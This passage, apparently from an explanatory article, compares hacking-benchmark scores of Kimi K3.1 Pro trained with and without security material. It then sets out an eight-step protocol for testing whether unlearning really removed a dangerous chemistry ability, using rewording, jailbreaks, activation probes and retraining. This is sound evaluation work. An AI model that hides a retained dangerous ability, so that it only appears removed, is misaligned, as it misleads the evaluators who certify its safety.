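| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without it (released) | 81% |

Additional training with the material raised the score by 57.2 points, and training without it still raised the score by 47.7 points, 83% as much. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot kept general coding tasks in the training. Hacking ability may therefore have grown along with general coding ability, as one would expect if exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding programs. The test also used recently disclosed flaws, so memorized solutions are a less likely explanation.

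The scoring may make the effect of the cuts look smaller than it was. According to Maier, a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, solving 90.5% of tasks would correspond to a 54% success rate per attempt, and solving 81% to a 43% rate. Even at 43% per attempt, the released model is still good at hacking.

The comparison doesn't show how well a model would hack if it had never read about hacking. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and the cuts did not remove what K3 had learned. More coding practice may have made that older knowledge more useful. The filter may also have missed some material. Telling these explanations apart would require training a model without security material from the beginning.

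The result also covers only one kind of task. NIST, the US standards agency, describes tests of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments, including a simulated attack on a company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. Running both versions of K3.1 Pro on this simulation would show whether the missing material matters more for a long attack than for a single flaw. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so it would also be useful to know how little security data the released version needs to reach 90.5%.

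### An order for the tests

A researcher who has to certify that a model can't help with a dangerous chemistry procedure could work through these steps, ordered from least to most effort. She can stop as soon as one of them reveals the ability.

1. **Write down the claim.** She states which of the four meanings of removal she intends, which questions belong to the domain, and how much retraining an attacker could afford. This rules out presenting a list of failed prompts as proof that the weights have changed.
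2. **Check that the unlearning did something and that the model still works.** She compares it with the original on the forget set, on harmless chemistry and on general tasks. This rules out an edit with no effect and a model that fails because it is broken.
3. **Repeat the known cases in new forms.** She rewords and translates the questions, changes their format, and moves the point where a quoted text begins. This rules out an edit that blocks only the original wording.
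4. **Draw new cases from the whole domain.** She samples each kind of question separately and reports a bound for each. This rules out the possibility that the developer deleted some stored answers and left the general skill intact, down to the success rate that her samples can detect.
5. **Try other routes.** She lets the model reason in writing, use tools and consult background material in the prompt. She also tries jailbreaks. This rules out the routes she tried, though a more inventive attacker may find others.
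6. **Look for traces.** She checks whether vectors associated with the procedure have changed and whether the original model can still read the answers from the unlearned model's activity. Intact traces refute the claim about the weights. If she finds none, she has ruled out storage only in the places and forms she checked.
7. **Retrain the model.** For separate facts, she retrains on some and tests on unrelated ones. For a skill, she compares the speed of relearning with that of a never-trained model of similar general ability. This rules out suppression that the amount of retraining she tried can undo.
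8. **Give the never-trained model the same prompts.** If it can also explain the procedure, the ability doesn't depend on the material that the developer tried to remove. Unlearning that material more thoroughly won't make the model safe, and the developer will have to restrict what the model does with its general knowledge of chemistry.
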